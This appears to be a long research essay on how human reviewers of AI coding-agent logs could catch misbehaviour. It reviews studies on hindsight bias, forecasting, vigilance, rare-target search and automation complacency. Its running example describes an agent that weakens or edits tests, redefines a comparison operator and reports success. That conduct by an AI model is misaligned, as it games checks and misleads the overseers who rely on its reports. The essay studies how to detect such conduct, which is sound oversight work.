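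Forecasting kept the students focused on the question but left them less time to explore, since both groups had the same 40 minutes. An evaluator with a specific question, such as whether a new prompt reduces cheating, might benefit from forecasting. A red-teamer looking for failures that nobody has thought of might do better to run more tests, as Chan suspected might be true of safety evaluations. But extra tests are useful only if someone thinks about the results, and some of the students who made no predictions were only clicking buttons, running as many as 36 experiments.

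### Anomalies that nobody points out

In the memory experiments, participants saw the correct answer on the screen and knew it was correct, so they could hardly fail to notice when they had been wrong. The billing reviewer sees several hundred steps, and step 212, where the agent weakened a test, is not flagged. The agent may even report at the end that everything went well. A reviewer who doesn't notice the weakened test won't be surprised by it, so better memory for surprising answers won't help.

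Physics demonstrations provide a little evidence about whether predicting an outcome helps people notice it. Students sometimes misperceive a demonstration, and many alter their memory of it to match their own ideas, according to *Classroom demonstrations*, a web page by the Mazur Group, a physics research team at Harvard. In mechanics and electricity courses at two large universities, roughly one in five student observations did not match what had happened. Students who predicted the outcome first were roughly 20% more likely to observe it correctly, even if their prediction was wrong.

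This is the most encouraging classroom result for overseers, since it concerns what people see as well as what they remember. But the students were watching one short event, and they learned which outcome mattered from being asked to predict it. A forecast about edited tests might similarly help a reviewer see an edited test. The result is much weaker evidence that the same forecast would help them see a redefined comparison operator, which was not on their form.

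A forecast could strengthen a mistaken belief. Suppose a reviewer predicts that the agent won't edit the tests, then misses the edit while reading the log. The reviewer will think the prediction came true and, if confirmed predictions are easy to remember, will have one more reason to trust the agent. Students watching a demonstration can make a similar mistake, but their teacher then explains what happened.

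Noticing contradictory evidence may not be enough either. Chinn and Brewer describe seven ways in which scientists and science students respond to data that contradict their theory. Only one is to accept the data and change the theory, and the other six all discount the data in some way. A reviewer who sees the edited test might similarly blame a confusing task description and keep the same view of the agent.

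These findings apply more directly to training than to live review. A company could collect old logs in which investigators have already established what the agent did. Trainees would forecast the agent's behaviour, read the log, record what they found and then see the investigators' findings. Like the students in the experiments, they would get a reliable answer, and they would also see which anomalies they had missed. In live work, reviewers could get such an answer only for logs that a second person had checked thoroughly, and the company should probably pass it on quickly. Brod's definition of predicting includes immediate feedback, so a correction that arrives three weeks later may teach the reviewer less.

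## Experiments on hindsight, overconfidence and forecasting practice

Trainees who make forecasts from old logs and then read the investigators' findings may decide that they had more or less expected those findings. Psychologists have studied this hindsight bias since the 1970s and have tried to reduce both it and overconfidence. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have scored many thousands of probability estimates about world events. People in these studies often recorded predictions, but the researchers mostly varied other things, such as whether people received training or had to give reasons.

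### Judging events after learning how they ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so most of these reports were false.

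Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In every one, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

Being told an outcome also changed which evidence people thought important. According to one line of the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this line 4.28 on average if they had read no outcome and 5.78 if they had read that the British won.

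People could not ignore an outcome when asked to. In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and tried to answer as if they hadn't. They still gave it a probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. In a third, 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. A manager who asks why a reviewer missed an edited test is in a similar position, and may blame the reviewer for overlooking signs that became clear only later. Managers may also judge the reviewer's decision by its result. In a preregistered replication, Feldman found this outcome bias even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

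The size of hindsight bias varies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. Almanac-style general-knowledge questions could produce unusually large effects. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online replication atlas, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed to replicate his result. A company should therefore measure the bias among its own reviewers before spending much to prevent it.

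### What a written forecast preserves

Fischhoff also describes a study of how accurately people remember their own predictions. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not.

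Too many of the events the forecasters had called extremely unlikely took place, but when they recalled their forecasts, almost none of the events they remembered describing that way had happened. Scoring the remembered forecasts would therefore have missed their main error, which a reviewer who rarely expects edited tests could also make.

*The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976) compared people who had committed to an answer with people who had not. In the first experiment, two groups of 40 answered 75 general-knowledge questions and stated their confidence. Both groups then immediately tried to repeat their responses to 25 of the questions, and one group saw the correct answers while doing so. A third group of 40 saw the 25 questions for the first time, with the correct answers marked, and said how they would have responded without the answers.

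People who had already answered remembered their choices well. Those who saw the correct answers misremembered 79 of 1,000 choices, and in 52 of these cases they wrongly remembered being right. Those who didn't see them misremembered 86, and wrongly remembered being right in 40. The bias was much clearer in the third group. On 19 of the 25 questions, the average probability they said they would have given the correct answer was higher than the average the other two groups had actually given.

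Answering first may therefore offer some protection even if nobody looks at the record again. However, people can remember a choice from the past hour more easily than they can imagine one they never made, and the Nixon study shows that memories drift over longer periods. Brod and colleagues also found that expectations stated after seeing the answer were closer to it than those stated before.

A written forecast keeps the original number, but it may not change how obvious the outcome feels. A reviewer could reread their 2% forecast, accept that they wrote it, and still feel that anyone could have predicted the edit. Fischhoff's studies of memory didn't test this, because nobody reread their original estimates before judging how predictable the events had been. The number also omits the evidence behind it, which people reinterpret once they know the outcome. Adding a short reason, such as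 "2%, because this looks like a one-line fix", would preserve some of that evidence.

Hindsight bias sometimes accompanies real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports that people's remembered estimates moved towards the truth even when they had learned only about other, similar objects, and that their estimates for new objects improved too. A reviewer who has learned more about an agent should use that knowledge in the next forecast, but the company should score the previous forecast from the written record rather than from memory.

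### Explaining results that did not happen

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. In three experiments with about 320 people, which Fischhoff reported in 1976, neither urging them to think carefully nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it had any appreciable effect. Warning overseers about the bias during training would therefore be a poor substitute for having them record their predictions on a dated form.

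Asking people to explain how an outcome could have been different can reduce hindsight bias. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which people read about the designs of scientific studies. Some learned the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. Those who had learned the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce them again. This difference shrank but did not disappear when people also had to explain how the study could have had the opposite result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 people, which found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between those who had learned the results and those who had not.

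An evaluator who has just seen an agent pass a safety test may likewise be too sure that it would pass again. Explaining afterward how the agent might have failed could reduce that confidence, even if the evaluator made no forecast.

Munnich and colleagues' own experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, found little hindsight bias. They suspect this is because all participants explained an alternative outcome before giving ratings. That fits the earlier result, but they had no comparison group that skipped the explanation.

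Asking people for too many thoughts about an alternative outcome can make it seem less likely. In an experiment by Sanna and colleagues (also described by Munnich and colleagues), people who had to give two thoughts about another way the Gurkha war might have ended rated that ending more likely, but those who had to give ten rated it less likely, probably because struggling to find ten made it seem far-fetched. Hirt and colleagues found that imagining alternatives reduced bias among people who enjoy mental effort, provided the alternative was easy to picture, such as a different strong basketball team winning its division. The benefit carried over to judgements about American football and television comedies. A review form should therefore ask for one or two plausible alternatives rather than a long list.

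### Reasons against an answer

The same technique can reduce overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions. For the first ten, each person chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer before doing the same. The results cover 68 people.

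| | Probability only | Reasons first, then probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability of being right | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Share of answers that were right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Stating a probability did not make people well calibrated. Their Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. Listing reasons removed more than two-thirds of the overconfidence without any feedback, but it took about three minutes per question. A reviewer who made one such forecast for each of forty logs a day would spend about two hours a day listing reasons.

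A second experiment, with 200 people, tried a shorter version. After choosing an answer, one group wrote a reason supporting it, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote just a reason against their answer showed a reliable improvement in calibration, and it was smaller than in the first experiment. That group's overconfidence was 5.2 points with the reason and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

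People found it hard to think of reasons against their own answer. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 people from the group asked for opposing reasons because they had written mostly supporting ones, though the improvement remained significant with them included. When people wrote one supporting and one opposing reason, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. Asking reviewers for "pros and cons" on a form might therefore help less than asking them only how they could be wrong.

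On these questions, listing reasons against an answer helped more than only stating a probability. The benefit may not extend to forecasts of rare misbehaviour. Listing reasons helped because people were overconfident, but a reviewer who forecasts 2% after checking past logs may already be about right. If thinking of ways the agent might cheat raised the forecast to 10% while the true rate was 2%, the expected Brier score would worsen from 0.0196 to 0.026. Reviewers could still list ways the agent might cheat to decide where to look in the log, without changing their forecast.

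Considering the opposite outcome might keep reviewers from defending a forecast once they start reading. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied how people interpret new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both cases, getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This worked both when people were directly instructed to do it and when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable. A reviewer who predicted an honest fix and then finds a changed test could ask how they would interpret the same edit if they had predicted cheating.

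Zenker (2018) discusses similar techniques for legal decisions and counts one as successful only if it changes the decision and the new decision meets the relevant standard. A technique that only made overseers doubt an agent more would therefore not count as successful.

### Scored practice

Feedback can also reduce overconfidence. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Koriat and colleagues report that the 12 trainees' overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points, which is close to the improvement from listing reasons.

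Almost all of the learning came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. Trainees probably learned a simple adjustment, such as writing 80% where they would once have written 90%. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so reviewers would probably get better practice from old coding logs than from trivia.

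Everyone in these sessions both stated probabilities and received scores, so the experiment supports scored practice as a whole. It can't show what the trainees would have gained from writing down unscored probabilities.

### The Good Judgment Project

The same limitation applies to the best-known evidence on forecasting. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms make more accurate probability estimates. The organisers compare entrants with each other, and all entrants have to forecast.

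*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research. The Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of five university-based groups that took part. Over two years, it collected more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people on 199 events, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015). These forecasters were more intelligent than the general population and knew more about politics.

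The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught forecasters to correct common biases, to average estimates when they had several, and to use reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. For example, a forecaster judging whether a president will lose office might start with how often presidents in similar situations have lost office. Mellers and colleagues found that both training and teamwork improved accuracy.

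*Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, in Pharmacy Times, reports that teams whose members shared information and discussed their reasons did about 10% better than individuals. If that means a Brier score 10% lower, a forecaster who would have scored 0.20 alone would score 0.18 in a team, which is a useful gain but would leave most of the error in place.

Selection also contributed. Each year the project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that their results did not slip towards the average the following year in either of two years. Some decline would be expected, because some of them must have been lucky. But they also had better teammates than before, so their continued success reflects both their own skill and their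 new teams.

Forecasters who updated their estimates more often were also more accurate. The project did not assign people to update, so frequent updating may be a sign of diligence rather than the cause of the accuracy. The billing reviewer's procedure has no direct equivalent, because the forecast locks before the log opens. The reviewer could revise the estimated rate only between logs.

Training, teamwork and selection are therefore plausible ways to improve overseers' forecasts. The tournament did not test whether making a forecast improves how a person interprets what comes next, because it had no group that followed the same events without forecasting them.

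### Forecasting research results before release

Forecasting scientific results is closer to an evaluator's work, since the forecaster knows a test's design and predicts its result. Viganola (2019) presented a project that tested five psychology hypotheses, each with 12 or 13 study designs. The results depended heavily on the design. For a hypothesis about negotiation and trust, 12 of 13 tests gave statistically significant support. For one about awareness of prejudice, seven tests gave significant support and five gave significant results in the opposite direction.

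Experts predicted much of this variation, both between hypotheses and between tests of the same hypothesis. An evaluator who knows a set of tests well might similarly predict which of them an agent will fail. The variation is also a reason to forecast each test separately, because an agent's result on one test of honesty may be weak evidence of how it will do on the next.

Viganola's results measure how well experts predicted, not whether predicting changed how they judged the findings. Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment comes closer to testing this. People who had not yet learned a result were more cautious about whether it would recur, but they were only imagining the result when they gave their ratings. A direct test would have half of a group of readers record forecasts, then show everyone the results and compare how much each half trusted weak and strong findings.

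### From world events to agent logs

The tournament collected about 200 forecasts per person in two years. A reviewer who made three forecasts on each of forty logs a day would pass that number on the second day. However, the reviewer would be short of reliable outcomes to check the forecasts against, because a weakened test, unlike a president's departure, can go unnoticed.

Suppose a second reader thoroughly checks 5% of the logs, chosen at random. The reviewer would get reliable outcomes for six forecasts a day and need about seven working weeks to reach 200 forecasts, which would cover only 67 logs. If agents edit tests in 2% of logs, only one or two of those 67 would contain an edit, too few to judge the reviewer's forecasts about edits.

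Checking more logs would help, but slowly. A reviewer who always predicts 2% when the true rate is 4% should see about eight edits in 200 checked logs, but has roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing four or fewer, which would make 2% look right or too high. Identifying the best forecasters would be even harder. Skilled and unskilled reviewers get similar Brier scores when events are rare, so a company that promoted the top 2% of reviewers by Brier score would probably be rewarding luck.

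The choice of logs matters as well as the number. Second readers often see only the logs that someone has flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 logs, 15 of the 64 flagged logs contained a real anomaly. A reviewer whose feedback came only from those 64 might conclude that agents misbehave 23% of the time, when the true rate was 2%.

Slow feedback should be least harmful to training in reference classes, because the company can pool checked logs from all its reviewers and calculate how often each agent has edited tests on each kind of task. A new reviewer could use those rates from the first day, though the company would have to collect new logs whenever it changed the model.

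## Experiments on vigilance and on expectations that hide anomalies

A reviewer who learns from pooled records that agents edit tests in only 2% of logs can make a better forecast, but may read the next log less carefully. In experiments on monitoring and visual search, people missed a larger share of problems when a machine's performance never varied and when problems were rare. Recording a forecast could weaken or strengthen either tendency.

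### Watching a machine that usually works

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's (1993) classic experiment on automation complacency, people had to catch a computer's failures while busy with other work. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and monitored a computer that corrected faults on four gauges. They knew the computer would miss some faults, and they had ten seconds to notice and correct each one it missed.

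Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the computer caught 14 in every block or 9 in every block. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, people with the variable computer caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant computer caught about a third on average.

When the computer's reliability was constant, whether it caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because earlier research suggested that routine and repetition lead people to settle on a fixed view of a device. The gap between the constant and variable groups was small in the first block and then grew. When the researchers switched off the automatic correction for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

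Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* therefore treats attention as the common cause of complacency and automation bias. People who trust a machine turn their attention elsewhere, so they may not look at the evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Experts are susceptible too, and simple practice does not prevent the problem.

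A coding agent that behaves well in 98% of logs resembles the constant computer, although that computer failed at least twice every ten minutes. Writing a forecast would briefly interrupt reviewers' routine, but it may become routine itself, and it comes before they start reading. Giving reviewers time to read logs without other work might help more than forecasts.

### Rare targets

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when half of them did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect, and their targets are even rarer. According to *Use-inspired basic research in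 medical image perception*, there are about three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

When targets become rare, people could become worse at telling them from harmless items, or they could demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test both possibilities. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items (0.13 standard deviations), but a very large shift towards answering "nothing there" (1.80 standard deviations). The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

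The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there" teaches people how rare targets are. Feedback at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six comparisons that tested this came from a single publication.

This is a problem for a company that wants well-calibrated reviewers, because quick feedback on every log would teach them the true rate of misbehaviour but could also make them more reluctant to flag anything. Weekly scores might avoid some of that harm, though the evidence is thin. With no feedback, reviewers might start to treat harmless edits as cheating, since people in some sorting tasks without feedback began to include milder cases when clear ones became rare.

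Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If lapses of attention cause most misses, a forecast written before opening the log may have little effect when the reviewer's mind wanders hundreds of steps into it.

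### Would "almost certainly fine" cause more misses?

A reviewer who writes "2%" already believes the log is almost certainly fine. Writing the number down does harm only if it strengthens that belief or makes the reviewer act on it more. Expectations affect what people find. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed some targets, and those people then found more of the real targets.

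Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows how an accurate expectation can lead to misses. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should flag a log when

strength of evidence > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the probability of an anomaly before reading the log. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is to appear in a log with an anomaly than in a normal one. If missing an anomaly is as bad as flagging a normal log, a reviewer who expects anomalies in half of all logs should flag a log whenever the evidence favours an anomaly at all. A reviewer who expects them in 10% of logs needs evidence with a strength of 9, and one who expects them in 2% needs a strength of 49.

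The next table applies this rule to 1,000 logs, 20 of which contain an anomaly. Its three hypothetical reviewers are equally good at telling anomalous logs from normal ones (each has a sensitivity, or d′, of 2), and they consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad.

| Share of logs the reviewer expects to contain an anomaly | Anomalies caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Total mistakes |
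|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 155 | 159 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 28 |
| 2% (the true rate) | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The best-calibrated reviewer makes the fewest mistakes but also catches the fewest anomalies. Real reviewers won't follow the formula exactly, but the experiments show that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In the formula, the two ratios cancel out if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, so a reviewer who expects 2% should flag as readily as the one in the top row. A company could therefore ask for honest forecasts and use a separate flag rule, based on how bad a miss is, to decide what goes to a second reader. Telling reviewers that misses are serious may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

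### Looking for one thing and missing another

A form with questions about particular events also directs reviewers' attention to those events. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

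*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists miss an abnormality that matters medically. Missing a gorilla in a lung scan may not matter, because the gorilla has no medical meaning, and critics made a similar objection about the gorilla that Yanai and Lercher hid in their dataset. In the study, 50 radiologists searched scans for lung cancer, and two-thirds missed a large breast mass in the last scan. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass.

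These radiologists were told what to find, and Yanai and Lercher gave some students hypotheses, so neither group made its own predictions. These studies are therefore better evidence about how to word a form than about forecasting. "Will the agent do anything the user would object to?" should narrow a reviewer's search less than "Will the agent edit a test?" But it is harder to score, because two people reading the same log may disagree about the answer.

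### Practice with real failures

Warning people that a machine can fail is much less effective than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, half of the students also encountered two faults that the aid missed, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

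The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% did not notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had encountered failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training, although each percentage is based on only about ten people.

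The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the session, the aid named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. One in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse pattern. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms.

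A company would therefore have to give its reviewers practice with each kind of failure it wants them to catch. Forecasting a 2% chance that the agent will misbehave is more like hearing the warning than like practice, because the reviewer acknowledges that the agent could misbehave but hasn't seen it do so. The students who heard only the warning missed most of the first failures, which suggests that acknowledging the possibility does little. But those students did not have to state a probability and then compare it with what happened.

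Another remedy is to have people do the machine's job from time to time, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes as a known way to prevent complacency. The billing reviewer, for example, might fix one bug in twenty without the agent. This is closer to giving a first answer than to predicting what the agent will do.

### Seeded test cases

Overseers can keep practicing on failures during live work if a company slips in cases with known problems. Many countries require this in airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Agencies use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

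In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding displays known to contain a target helps people find real targets. In the first experiment, students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Students found a larger share of these Ts, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and were each followed by feedback.

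In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the seeded displays contained the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. The third experiment used both letters, one in 80% of the seeded displays and the other in 20%, and tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Seeding raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students did not inspect more items before deciding that a display had no target. They started with items that looked like the letter they had seen most often in the seeded displays.

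If a company seeded logs only with edited tests, its reviewers might therefore get better at finding edited tests but remain just as likely to miss a redefined comparison operator. Seeding also takes a lot of time, because at the first experiment's rate of one seeded display in six, reviewers would have to read 20% more logs.

Seeding may also interfere with forecasting. Becker and colleagues conclude from a fourth experiment that seeded cases work by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone. Reviewers who regularly see seeded logs might therefore catch more real misbehaviour but overestimate how often agents misbehave. The company could tell reviewers the seeding rate and ask for forecasts about real logs only, but if reviewers then believe that real misbehaviour is rare, some of the benefit of seeding might be lost.

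Most other remedies have done worse. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues report that showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at didn't help. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases were no better than having two people screen each case.

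Of these remedies, a forced delay is probably the most like a one-minute forecast. It did not remove the low-prevalence effect in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, although Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which it reduced the shift towards answering "nothing there". In both cases, people could see the display while they waited, whereas a forecaster makes a prediction before opening the log.

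Changing the instructions worked better. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva had people pick an item and then decide whether it was a target. Becker and colleagues consider the method impractical for baggage screening because every bag would produce a suspect item. It might suit agent logs better. A reviewer could pick the most suspicious step in each log, and a second reader would then have only that step to judge. But most of these steps would be harmless, so the second reader might start to dismiss them all.

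### When the AI gives no answer

People can also miss problems when an AI withholds its output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition needed its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI always gave a score for every condition. For the other 134, it withheld its wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

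The table covers only the conditions for which the AI withheld its score or would have done so. About 89% of those scores were wrong.

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI's score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. After the three cases without AI, the clinicians in this group had to confirm that when the AI withheld a score, its prediction could be either positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians still treated a withheld score as a negative prediction, or that the conditions with scores came to mind more easily. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never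 used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

When a monitoring program marks suspicious steps in a log, an overseer could make the same mistake by treating the unmarked steps as safe. The clinicians made this mistake even though they had to rate the probability of all three conditions before choosing treatments. But they gave those ratings after seeing the AI's scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether rating the conditions before seeing the scores would have helped.

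### When finding a problem makes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2,784-person annotation experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Participants checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. They accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

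A prediction procedure could create the same incentive. If reviewers have to explain every mismatch between forecast and log, a reviewer who finds an edited test has to account for the 2% forecast, while one who overlooks it can move on to the next log. Requiring the same amount of writing for every log, for example by having reviewers name the most suspicious step, would remove that incentive.

Beck and colleagues measured people's attitudes to AI in a separate survey before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the researchers recorded. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. This correlation doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. But a company that kept forecasts could see which reviewers expected the least trouble from an agent, and have someone recheck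 more of the logs they had reviewed.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people catch more failures in a long monitoring task when they have to predict the machine's behaviour. Researchers have instead varied the machine's reliability, the number of targets, the feedback and the training.

One obstacle is the number of logs such an experiment would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%, researchers would need to show each group about 90 anomalies, and more if some reviewers were much better than others. If 2% of logs contained an anomaly, each group would have to review about 4,500 logs.

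Seeding one log in ten would reduce this to 900, but it would also make anomalies seem common and so weaken the effect that makes reviewers miss them. A large company could keep the seeding rate low and pool results from many reviewers over several months. Half the reviewers would forecast before reading, and the other half would spend the same extra minute on the log. Some seeded anomalies should be of kinds the forecast form doesn't mention, because a form could help reviewers find the listed kinds but make them more likely to miss the rest.

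## Workplaces that record a judgement before the machine's result is seen

Nobody has run that trial on agent logs, but some professions already control the order in which people see evidence and advice. Many radiologists read a scan before the computer's marks appear, and some forensic examiners describe a fingerprint from a crime scene before they see the suspect's. Other workplaces, such as Catalan prisons, show staff the machine's rating and ask them to confirm it. The people in these studies are mostly trained staff doing real or realistic work, unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments on answering first. They record their own judgement of a case rather than predict what the machine will do, so these studies provide evidence about answering first.

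### Reading a scan before or after the computer marks it

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three ways to use AI on medical images. In second-reader mode, which many approved products use, the radiologist reads the scan unaided, then sees the software's marks and looks again. In concurrent mode, the marks are visible from the start. In first-reader mode, the software picks out suspicious areas and the radiologist judges only those. A billing reviewer who read only the steps that a monitoring program had marked would be working in first-reader mode.

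Looking again with the computer's marks usually finds more disease, but it can also produce more false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after screening had cleared them. Radiologists caught the cancer in 32% of readings without the computer and 42% with it, but their recalls of healthy women also rose, from 17% of readings to 24%. The marks made radiologists more willing to recall women but hardly better at telling who had cancer. Their d′, a measure of that ability calculated here from these rates, was about 0.50 without the computer and 0.51 with it.

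*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans.

| | Second-reader mode | Concurrent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate without the software | 21% to 73% | 64% to 72% |
| Hit rate with the software | 38% to 86% | 80% to 84% |
| Average change in reading time per scan | 78 seconds longer | 11 seconds shorter |
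| 95% confidence interval for that change | 58 seconds shorter to 213 longer | 499 seconds shorter to 476 longer |

Hit rates rose in both modes. The data on reading time are too sparse to show a difference. False alarms rose with the software in four of the five studies that counted them. The two columns mostly describe different hospitals, software and patients, so comparing them can't show which order is better. Singh and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

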